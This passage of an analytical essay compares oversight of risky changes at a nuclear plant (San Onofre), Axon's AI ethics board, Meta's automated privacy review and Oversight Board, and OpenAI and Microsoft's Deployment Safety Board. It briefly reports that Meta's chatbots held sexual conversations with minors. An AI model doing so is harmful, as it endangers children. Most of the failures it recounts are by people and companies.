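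NRC staff disagreed among themselves about almost every step. Two branch chiefs who reviewed the papers for the inspector general thought the agency should not have closed the matter. The regional office replied that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for pipe calculations at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. Edison had maintained that there was no change of method, and the acting head of the NRC's reactor office also doubted that there had been one. He could not say whether the project as a whole had needed an amendment. A former deputy head of the regional office believed, with hindsight, that it had, because the design increased the likelihood of a malfunction by more than a minimal amount. Some of his colleagues agreed that the project had met this criterion but thought it unfair to penalise Edison for something it had not known.

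Dapas and colleagues concluded in 2015 that Edison's decision had been consistent with the rule. They upheld the minor violation, and they accepted that an operator should address each relevant change to its safety report in the screening. The NRC Office of the Inspector General had found at least 14 changed methods that Edison's screening did not mention. Some of these might have been harmless, but nobody checked, partly because the plant had closed. The documents show that the screening was deficient, but not that a proper one would have led to an NRC review of the generators.

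The faulty flow model could not have triggered the criterion on calculation methods in any case, because that criterion covers only methods described in the plant's safety report, which the operator maintains. An inspector on the special team looked for the method Edison had used to model the flow in the old generators and found that the report did not describe one, so legally Edison had not departed from it. Dapas and colleagues noted that the report contained little detail on the generators' design, which manufacturers generally treat as proprietary.

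Some members of the public suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid an amendment. NRC staff saw nothing wrong with doing so. The industry's guidance expressly allows an operator to redesign a change so that it needs no approval, and Dapas and colleagues argued that a change within the criteria is safe enough by definition. This is reasonable if the operator's estimates are right. At San Onofre, the modelling error that put the generators' tubes at risk also made the design look acceptable, so engineers applying the criteria honestly could still have concluded that the design needed no review.

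### Would a full review have caught the fault?

If the NRC would have approved the generators anyway, a wrong ruling did not cause the damage. The head of the regional office at the time of the leak told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the generators were "basically unlicensable". His former deputy also thought that the NRC would never have approved the design. Both men knew by then that the design had failed, which a reviewer of the application would not have known. But the regional head named something that a reviewer could have noticed beforehand. Edison's design accepted a void fraction, the share of gas in the mixture flowing around the tubes, of up to 95%, while no other plant exceeded 90%. He expected that a reviewer would have asked why.

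The acting head of the reactor office did not believe that a licence review would have found the problem, and the new deputy head of the region pointed out that reviewers may accept the output of an operator's model without finding the error in it. A former head of the reactor office said that it was not the NRC's job to make sure that an operator bought good generators. But one of the agency's most senior managers, who summed up the episode as "They screwed it up and we didn't pick it up," thought that a review could potentially have found the fault.

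Dapas and colleagues treated the ruling and the fault as separate matters. Section 50.59 determines who must approve a change. A different rule requires the operator to verify its designs, and the NRC found that Edison had broken it. They also reported that the agency's review guidance was vague about vibration in steam generator tubes, and that no steam generator in the world was known to have vibrated this way before. Both facts make it less likely that a routine review would have caught the fault. But they also found that flow conditions in the new generators appeared to lie outside the range in which other plants had operated successfully. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran his own model of the flow and got results inconsistent with Edison's. A review that included an independent calculation would have had a fair chance of catching the fault, while one that relied on Mitsubishi's figures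 would probably have depended on somebody pursuing the void fraction.

### Inspectors who sample the rulings

The NRC inspects a sample of operators' rulings every three years. At the national average rates, Edison would have done about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations for San Onofre's two reactors between inspections. The team that came in August 2009 examined 15 changes that Edison had screened out (roughly 0.5% of the screenings) and eight evaluations (roughly 27%), along with 12 permanent modifications to the plant. The NRC can get a fair idea from such a sample of how an operator applies the eight criteria, but it learns very little about the changes that the operator never tests against them.

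Inspectors try to pick the changes that matter most to safety, and in 2009 they picked the new generators for Unit 2 but found nothing wrong. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, two of the three inspectors had qualified about 14 months before, and the third was still in training. The one assigned to the package had joined the NRC straight from college and was on about his second inspection of this kind. He recalled spending two or three days on it. When shown the unlisted changes of method five years later, he said he would immediately issue a violation if he found such a gap now and the operator could not justify it.

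More experienced readers found problems that the team had missed. One branch chief said that without more documents, he would have had no assurance that Edison's package could pass an inspection. The package, for example, described the new materials as "a vast improvement" without supporting the claim. Both branch chiefs also thought that the standard inspection allowed too few hours for a package of this size. Another NRC inspection report, in March 2010, relied partly on the 2009 result, so the same quick reading supported both reports.

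The former head of the reactor office judged the wider record more favourably. Over 12 years, NRC inspections had produced 138 findings about operators' use of section 50.59, none of them particularly significant for safety. That count is weak evidence, since San Onofre's package had passed the same kind of inspection. He also cited the steam generators at other plants, which are stronger evidence because a badly designed generator eventually leaks. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under section 50.59, and six had done so after a licence amendment.

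One of the branch chiefs explained that NRC inspections usually come too late to prevent a change, because the operator has finished the work or is well on the way. But here the agency had three years' notice of Edison's plan, and its inspectors read the package just before installation began. They could have raised questions while the generators were still outside the reactor building. Members of the public can petition the NRC to act, as Friends of the Earth did, but they had little reason to do so before the leak.

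### What the written record made possible

Because Edison had to write down its reasons, investigators could dispute them years later. The NRC Office of the Inspector General compared the 2009 screening with the plant's safety report and listed what was missing. The branch chiefs could check individual sentences against the guidance. The Common Rule doesn't require a university to record its reasons when it exempts a study.

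When the inspector general's staff asked the NRC whether Edison should have screened the 14 unlisted methods, the agency answered that it did not have enough information and that the rule did not require screening records anyway. The NRC also made little use of the documents it did receive. Its project managers were supposed to review each operator's updated safety report within 90 days, considering the section 50.59 summary of changes made without approval. The inspector general's staff checked 21 recent updates and found that the project managers had reviewed five on time and nine after more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the summaries.

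In the 2015 staff review, Dapas and colleagues left the rule unchanged, concluding that it remained adequate for large and complex replacements. The former regional head had suggested requiring an amendment for any major component of the reactor's cooling system, which would have taken the screening decision away from the operator in those cases. The reviewers planned to withdraw the NRC's endorsement of a misleading sentence in the industry's guidance, one that Edison had quoted in its evaluation. They also planned to remind operators to cover every relevant change in the safety report, and to tell them that a hand calculation also counts as a method.

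The NRC planned formal staff training on section 50.59 and clearer instructions for reviewing operators' reports, but decided against more inspection hours. It also began writing guidance under which staff would first check whether a new steam generator resembled designs that had already worked, and examine it in detail if it did not. Inspectors would be able to use this guidance even when the operator had decided that the new generator needed no license amendment. The eight criteria in force in July 2026 were the same ones that Edison had applied.

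## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes the Taser and is the largest American producer of body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and promised to consult it. No regulator required Axon to put its products through an ethics review, and Axon itself decided when its promise applied.

### What Axon promised to bring

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked. The board then had eleven members, from fields including computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. It paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Members signed non-disclosure agreements covering products in development, but could discuss a product freely once Axon had made it public.

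At its first meeting, the board drew up operating principles, written as commitments from Axon. The company would give the board an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons of any new AI application or police technology it was considering that might carry "substantial ethical risks". It would also consult the board "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns". Axon's staff had to decide which risks were substantial, and the principles did not delay a product that nobody referred to the board. The board also had no veto, because Axon had created it to advise and "not to formally approve particular products".

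In an open letter of April 2018, about 40 civil rights groups had urged the board to make sure that it reviewed all of Axon's digital products. The members found that they had neither the time nor the expertise to examine every product and update. They received only a short briefing on the Taser 7 stun gun, for example, and concentrated on AI products that Axon was considering or developing.

Within those limits, the board had considerable control over its agenda. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, drafted the agendas in consultation with Axon's staff, and its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board. Members could raise subjects that Axon had not, and as of June 2019 the company had answered every request for information. One member served as an ombudsperson to whom employees could bring concerns, which was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense.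 The board therefore had a kind of call-in power, but Axon did not have to wait for its answer before launching a product.

Early on, Axon tended to tell the board too much. Its staff spent so much of the first meetings presenting product ideas that little time was left for discussion. They later sent briefings in advance. The members called the company "fastidious" about keeping to the principles.

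### Advice that Axon took

In its first major advice, in 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, in which software compares a face with a database of known people. Axon agreed, "given the current state of the technology", according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

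This was a real concession, though Axon may have given up little by making it, since it had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. Axon's withdrawal of a new tool for collecting data from social media was a better test of the board's influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members later cited that decision as evidence of the difference they had made.

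### From a limited pilot to drones in schools

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The board studied the idea for over a year. It evaluated only the use it found most persuasive, and Axon accepted that limit. This use was a pilot program in which police would send in the drone when an officer would be in danger approaching an armed person and might otherwise use a gun.

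*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board designed safeguards for the pilot and then voted on whether it should go ahead with all of them in place. A lock would prevent the Taser from firing until a supervisor had confirmed that the use of force was allowed. The police would need authorisation from a legislature, and an officer would have to be at the scene.

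In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The minority thought a trial in a few cities was worthwhile because American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The majority took the possibility of reducing those deaths seriously but doubted that police agencies would keep to the safeguards. They argued that agencies often fail to enforce their own policies, and that officers dismissed for misconduct in one place find work in another. The board had begun to write a public report but had not yet explained its reasons to Axon.

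On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York. The following week, Axon told its ethics board that it was about to announce Taser drones for schools. The members had only a few days' notice, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Firm proposes Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings* (2022). They wrote a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable".

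Axon went ahead on Thursday 2 June, announcing in a press release that it had "formally begun development" of the drone, would have a working proof of concept in 2023 and expected a full solution in 2024 (Axon, 2022). Its executives said schools might keep the drones in their ceilings, and a remote operator would fly them using the schools' cameras. Unlike the false reports of approval at issue in OpenAI's case, the release disclosed that a majority of the board had advised against proceeding with police drones. Axon also tweeted the members' new objection. It said it had asked the board to look at the subject again because of the shootings, so it was seeking further advice on a plan it had already made public.

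On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning from the board, which by then had twelve members. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a pause "in light of feedback", according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their resignation statement the next day. They objected to the plan itself, particularly its live surveillance of schools, which the board had warned Axon against for years. They also wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the limited pilot, so at least one of the nine had supported it.

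### "An idea, not a product"

Smith answered that a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product" and that the delivery date was "not an actual launch timeline", Police Magazine reported. He had presented the announcement as the start of a public discussion, and he said he had raised the possibility of such a product with the board before. Friedman, in an interview carried in PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, said that what Smith called a necessary public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board". He said he saw no reason to hurry, because Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years even on its own best timeline.

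Smith's defence holds for the promise to discuss new products before launching them, since Axon had launched nothing and no school could buy the drone. But the company had also promised the board a discussion of risky technologies it was *considering*, which would include ideas. The defence also fits poorly with Axon's release, in which Smith said the company would "begin formal product development".

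Axon could have argued instead that the board had already discussed the plan, since it had spent a year on Taser drones. That would have meant treating the school plan as the same proposal, much as the Zurich researchers went on to personalised arguments without returning to their ethics commission. But the school plan was very different, because the board had wanted an officer at the scene even in a limited pilot, and Axon now proposed a remote operator and drones permanently installed in schools. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use. It had never evaluated that use or designed safeguards for it.

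The former members maintain that Axon had promised to consult them before "such announcements or decisions". The principles published in 2019 do not mention announcements, so this reading goes somewhat beyond the text. They also set no minimum notice. A few days gave the members a bare opportunity to discuss the plan, and they used it to object. They did not have time to review the plan as they had reviewed the pilot, and Axon published it without resolving their objections. Axon broke its promise on any ordinary understanding of consultation, but the wording was loose enough for the company to deny it.

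### What the resignations achieved and what they cost

The board's vote and its unanimous statement had not stopped the announcement. Axon paused the project within hours of the news that nine members were leaving. Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations. Smith mentioned only "feedback", which could include criticism from others, but the timing supports the former members' account.

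Resigning also helped the members explain themselves publicly. In January 2023, they and the Policing Project published the reasons for the vote and the full list of safeguards, which other companies and legislators could use. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, so they could discuss the drone only because Axon had already disclosed it. If the company had developed the school version quietly, they could have resigned but could not have told the public why.

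Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. By the time the former members published their report, Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to try to make weaponised drones more acceptable. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a military drone maker. Neither step put a Taser drone in a school, but the members who had spent a year studying the technology no longer had a say in what Axon did next.

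They also gave up their access. In their statement, the nine described an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were making and, more importantly, thinking about making. Members who stay can use that knowledge to object before a company has spent much on a design. The board disbanded soon after the nine left. A threat to resign can restrain a company for years, but members can carry it out only once. A company willing to bear a few days of bad publicity can then choose new advisers.

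### The new council and the Edmonton cameras

Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council (EEAC). Axon says in *Innovating Responsibly* that it seeks "external feedback from our EEAC and others when implementing AI". The council may therefore comment on AI products, but this wording is looser than the old principles. A company can seek feedback when it implements a technology without consulting anyone while deciding whether to develop it. Feedback is also not approval, so on this description the council has no more of a veto than the board had.

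In December 2025 Axon returned to face recognition, the subject of the old board's first major advice, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras with watch lists of about 7,000 people. According to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, about 50 officers wore the cameras during daylight, and the trial was to run until the end of the month. The officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol, because staff analysed the results later at the station. Axon had not built the recognition software and declined to name the supplier, which Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) identifies as the Israeli company Corsight AI.

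The old board had planned to reconsider face recognition on body cameras if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. By 2025 that board no longer existed, and Smith said the technology was accurate enough for a trial. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so the technology probably did not meet the board's condition of equal performance. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, much as he had called the school drone an idea.

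The Daily Herald's account mentions no review by Axon's council, or by any other ethics body, before the trial began, but Axon and the police disclosed few details, so one may have taken place. Friedman said the company had "found an agency willing to go ahead" and objected that it was proceeding without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

Alberta's rules did require the police to submit a privacy assessment to an outside reviewer, the province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod. She received it on 2 December, the day Axon and the police announced the trial. McLeod maintained that the police needed her office's approval first. The police replied that the regulation required only the "submission" of an assessment and did not require them to wait for feedback, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. On the police's reading, a trial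 can start before the regulator has had any chance to affect it, even when the regulator receives every assessment on time.

Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* notes that McLeod's office warned it might not finish its review before the trial ended. After the trial, the Edmonton Police Commission, the force's civilian overseer, was to examine the results with one of the police chief's committees and then consider further testing. In April 2026, while McLeod was still reviewing the assessment, the commission said it had no objections to the project and had followed its standard oversight process.

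## Meta's automated risk screening and its Oversight Board

Axon chose to promise its ethics board a say, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is under a legal order to review its products before launch. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about their privacy, violating a 2012 settlement. The new terms took effect in 2020 and last at least 20 years.

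### The review that the FTC requires

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Meta introduces "each new or modified product, service, or practice" that collects, uses or shares personal information. The review must assess the risks to that information, the safeguards and the notice users receive, and Meta must record the outcome. A nuclear operator can screen out most changes before evaluating them, but the order leaves Meta little room to do so, because even a small change in how it handles personal data needs some review.

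The order leaves more room for argument about how thorough the review should be. If a change poses a "material risk", Meta must also write a Privacy Review Statement, which covers the data involved, the risks, the safeguards and any known safeguards it rejected, with its reasons. The order gives examples of material risk, such as a completely new product, one aimed at minors or one that uses health or biometric data. In other cases Meta judges what is material, which affects who hears about the project. Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers summarise these statements for the chief executive and an outside assessor. Projects without a statement appear only in a list of decisions in an appendix. The chief executive must certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, but he may rely on the summaries, so he can sign without reading anything about a project that his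 staff rated as low-risk.

A committee of independent directors oversees the compliance officers, and Meta cannot remove an officer without the committee's consent. The committee meets the assessor at least quarterly, with management absent for part of the meeting. Meta selects the assessor, subject to approval by the committee and the FTC, and the assessor reports every two years on whether the programme works. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's statements in these reports. The FTC can remove the assessor, demand documents and question Meta's staff under oath.

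These checks all cover the programme as a whole. Nobody outside Meta has to approve a product, and the order doesn't require a human to carry out the review. The order also covers only privacy. A change to the software that ranks posts may need a privacy review because it uses personal data in a new way, but the order doesn't require Meta to check whether the change will spread violent posts or false rumours. Meta has examined those dangers in separate "integrity" reviews.

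The FTC later alleged that Meta had misrepresented Messenger Kids, its messaging app for children. In 2023 the agency proposed a stricter order, under which Meta could not release a new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied. A weak programme would have delayed launches, whereas the existing order lets Meta keep launching products while it fixes the problems. Meta has resisted the proposal. Its lawyer told a federal judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If that is right, the FTC may be unable to impose the stricter order on its own authority.

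### From reviewers to a questionnaire

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and a new feature could not go out to billions of users until they had approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, used internal documents to describe the new process. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project gets it.

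Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports an average caseload of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. At 90%, about 1,620 would get an automated answer and about 180 would go to human reviewers, who could spend far longer on each. The effect on product safety depends on how many of the dangerous projects are among the 180.

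Other people now make many of the judgments that reviewers used to make, and they make them at different times. Whoever writes the questionnaire makes some of them. For example, a team might give a chatbot a memory so that it can refer back to earlier conversations. The team must state on the form whether the feature collects a new type of data. They truthfully answer no, because Meta already stores the messages, and the software returns the usual requirements on storage and deletion. A human reviewer might have asked how a lonely 14-year-old would respond to a chatbot that remembered her secrets. That question is on the form only if its designers thought of it in advance.

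Specialists also exercise judgment when they write the requirements. Meta has built hundreds of reusable requirements into the system, such as a rule that Meta must delete a user's data within a set time when asked. If a new product falls outside them, as some AI products do, senior experts decide what to do, and Meta turns their decision into a new requirement. This makes reviews more consistent and saves the experts from solving the same problem repeatedly. But each new requirement also lets software handle more products alone. A later product may fit the requirement and still differ in a way that would have worried the experts, much as the inspectors at San Onofre accepted a calculation method because other plants had used it for "similar" purposes.

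The remaining judgment lies with the product team, which describes its own project, decides whether to ask for a human review and confirms that it has met the conditions. The team therefore largely controls whether a human reviews its project, even though the duty behind that review comes from the FTC. Meta also runs continuous compliance checks and uses AI to find code that may break the rules, so it does not rely entirely on the team's word. These checks can show whether a feature deletes data on time, but they are less likely to show that the team misunderstood a question, as many investigators seem to have done in the universities' trial of an online exemption form. Meta has published no comparable test of its questionnaire.

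### Meta's defence and the objections

Meta replied to NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. According to the documents, though, Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. Both statements can be true, because a minor change to a teenager's account settings may be a low-risk decision in a sensitive area. Whether a person reviews such a change would then depend largely on who rates its risk.

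The value of the audits depends on their size and timing, which Meta has not disclosed. Suppose one in a hundred of the 1,620 monthly automated decisions is seriously wrong, and auditors check a random 5% of all 1,620. They would review 81 decisions a month and find, on average, fewer than one of the 16 mistakes. Over a year they could learn roughly how often the system fails, but most of the faulty products would already have launched.

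Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams. This only partly answers the objection, because even if engineers are rewarded for both speed and privacy, managers can notice a missed launch more easily than a missed risk. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition meant "higher risks". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought automated flagging could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks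 on it.

*Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that arise from how people use a technology, or make up for flawed company policies. It cites Meta's chatbots, which had sexual conversations with minors until news reports led the company to change its rules. This example is better evidence of flawed policies than of the limits of automation. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the chatbot guidelines. Automated review would not have corrected their mistake, and could have repeated it for every later chatbot within seconds.

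Meta's staff have described the software in different ways. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* cites a June 2025 post by Rob Sherman, a privacy and AI policy leader at Meta, who said that the tool flags the legal and policy requirements for a product and has no role in decisions about risk. In the process NPR described, there is little difference between the two, because the list of requirements serves as an approval if the team confirms that it has met them and nobody else checks.

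Human reviewers may also have lost the power to delay a launch. EMARKETER cites a February 2025 report in *The Information* that privacy teams might lose that power. This would matter as much as the automation, because a product manager who can launch without a reviewer's approval has little reason to seek it. Decisions about EU products and data were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, so the change may be smaller there.

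In October 2025 Meta cut the number of staff who do this work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo by Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for product. Protti said that moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had produced more accurate and reliable results, and that the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas. According to the article, it is plausible that Meta had simply improved its processes after years of hurried hiring. The cuts could still weaken the safeguards that Meta's defence relies on, because the audits and the difficult cases need experienced people.

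Protti (2026) gave a fuller account that March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. AI now does a "first pass" in most cases. It also fills in documents in advance and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them, earlier than reviewers usually saw them under the old system. Experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases, and manual processes are meant to be a fallback. Protti reports "dramatically better outcomes" but does not give the error rate, the number of decisions that experts reversed or the share of projects that a person sees before launch. Catching faults earlier is an advantage if the system finds the right ones, and Meta has the records needed to check this.

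### What reaches the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, Meta's better-known review body, began accepting cases in 2020. It rules on whether the company was right to remove a post or leave it up, and has no role in product launches. Meta wrote the board's charter, and a separate trust formally appoints its members.

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review Meta's decision to take down their post or leave up someone else's. Meta's *Further asked questions* lists posts, photos, videos, comments and shares as eligible, while groups, pages, events and advertisements are due to become eligible later. Meta can also refer cases it considers "significant and difficult". Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020) explains that the board chooses which cases from users and the company to hear, if any.

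This gives the board something close to a call-in power. If a user has appealed, Meta cannot keep an embarrassing post from the board by declining to refer the case. Axon's board had no comparable way around the company, except through employees who might approach its ombudsperson. But users can only bring disputes about content. Only Meta can ask the board for a *policy advisory opinion*, which examines a rule or practice in general, so Meta largely controls whether the board reviews a policy directly or only through individual posts.

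The board's rulings on content bind Meta. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook promised to carry them out promptly and, where feasible, to apply them to copies of the same content. The board may also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject. Meta may therefore have to restore a photograph but can keep the rule that led to its removal.

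The Oversight Board's selection of a case can change the outcome even before the board rules. *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a category of "summary" decisions, for cases in which Meta reversed its decision on a post after the board had picked it. Meta reviewed those posts again because the board had picked them. Most appeals are never selected. In 2022 the board received about 1.3 million appeals and published a dozen full decisions.

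### Cross-check and the changes of January 2025

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the scale of cross-check, a Meta programme that gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before their posts were removed. Their posts could stay up while staff considered them, whereas Meta might delete an ordinary user's post at once. The programme was a form of screening, because someone had to decide whose posts received the extra review.

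The board had already had an opportunity to examine cross-check. Early in 2021 the company referred its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts to the board and asked for advice on how to treat political leaders. It did not mention cross-check until the board asked whether it had moderated Trump's account in the ordinary way. The board later called the omission unacceptable. After the newspaper's report, the company requested an advisory opinion on the programme, and in December 2022 the board published one with 32 recommendations. The board reported that cross-check decisions took more than five days on average, long enough for a harmful post to reach most of its audience. The board could investigate the programme thoroughly once Meta had asked, but it could not have selected the programme itself, because the appeals it chose from were about posts.

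On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. It did not submit the changes to the Oversight Board for review first, and the board's charter did not require it to. In a statement that day, the board welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. It was more critical in April, in a group of rulings on individual posts issued more than three months after the new rules took effect. The board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily, departing from its regular procedure, and had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. It recommended that Meta assess those effects.

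An earlier review might not have changed the outcome, since the board's policy advice does not bind Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had publicly committed to the new approach. But it would have required Meta to explain its reasons, and perhaps to disclose what it had assessed, while the company could still change the rules without publicly backing down. A rule about what people may say does not in itself change how Meta collects, uses or shares personal data, so the January changes could escape both the privacy review the FTC requires and review by the board.

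The board has continued to press Meta on issues beyond individual posts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June the board raised "serious questions" about due process when Meta deactivates accounts. In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account, the Brazilian elections and other upcoming votes around the world. The co-chairs can publish such statements without waiting for an appeal, but only the board's decisions on cases are binding on Meta.

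Meta's risk review covers roughly 60 projects a day, five times as many as the full decisions the Oversight Board published in all of 2022. The review happens before launch, when products are easier to change, but for most projects, nobody outside the product team may look closely. The board hears arguments, publishes its reasons and can overrule the company, but usually only after a post has done its harm. Meta could connect the two by letting the board choose product reviews or draft policies to examine. The board would then need to know which reviews and drafts exist, and the list of privacy decisions that Meta already sends its assessor every quarter would cover only some of them.

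## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds its models into products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies ran the Deployment Safety Board together to review powerful new models before either company released them. Meta's reviewers handle only Meta's launches, but OpenAI and Microsoft both had the same models, so the arrangement depended on both companies bringing their releases to the board.

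Microsoft described what triggered a review in a policy statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the process in 2021, the company said, and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one would go to the safety board before its first release or its use in a later product. Microsoft said GPT-4 had gone through the process.

Very little else about the board's rules is public. The companies did not publish the thresholds, and outsiders do not know who applied them, how the members voted or whether a small test counted as a release. According to Microsoft's description, the trigger was self-applied. Without the text of the rules, outsiders cannot say with confidence whether a faster version of an approved model needed a new approval.

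The reviews may have been rough. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was an OpenAI director until November 2023, later testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *The Verge* that she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. An approval therefore meant that someone had reviewed the model, but it was weak evidence that the model was safe.

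The directors, a separate group from the safety board, governed the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. In November 2023 they dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Three episodes involving the safety board had contributed to their distrust of him.

### Three approvals reported, one given

In winter 2022, a few months before GPT-4's public release, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises this account from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

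This false report of approval affected the directors more than the safety board, which knew what it had approved. Directors can ask when a pending decision will come and what the difficulty is, but they have little reason to ask anything once they hear that the reviewers have agreed. Toner found the discrepancy because she inquired anyway.

The safety board had not approved two enhancements when Altman said it had. GPT-4 had not yet come out, so the board could still have approved them before release. The episode is good evidence that the directors received wrong information, but it does little to show that OpenAI released either enhancement without review.

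Al-Sibai notes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey's book draws on dozens of interviews with insiders. Toner gave a broader account in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked. She was well placed to know, but she had also voted to fire him, and she faced no penalty for exaggerating in an interview. The safety board's list of approvals would be better evidence than the book or the interview.

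### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, before the safety board had reviewed the model, and users did not know which model they were using, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article relays an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*.

The directors learned of the test by chance. In Hagey's account, an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test, as Windows Central also reports.

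Accounts differ on how far OpenAI was to blame for the release. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a point-by-point reading of Hagey's reporting, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. If OpenAI did object, its staff had respected the review, but Microsoft could still release the model without it because Microsoft had its own copy and its own customers and did not need OpenAI's help to start. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but had no authority over anyone at Microsoft, though under either account Altman could have told them what had happened.

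In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to *The New York Times*. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the company had used any OpenAI model in it, but Microsoft later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests in India with an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. An admission by the company that ran the test is stronger evidence than its critics' recollections, and it makes this the only one of the three episodes in which a release clearly came before its review.

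The test probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told a federal court in May 2026 that the model posed no great risk, but she objected to the example the test set. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she wanted the company to set "strong precedents" while the technology was still becoming more powerful. Her point is persuasive even if the test was harmless, because the safety board existed to make that judgment and Microsoft began the test without waiting for it. If staff learn that they can skip a review when they feel sure of the answer, they will also skip it when their answer is wrong.

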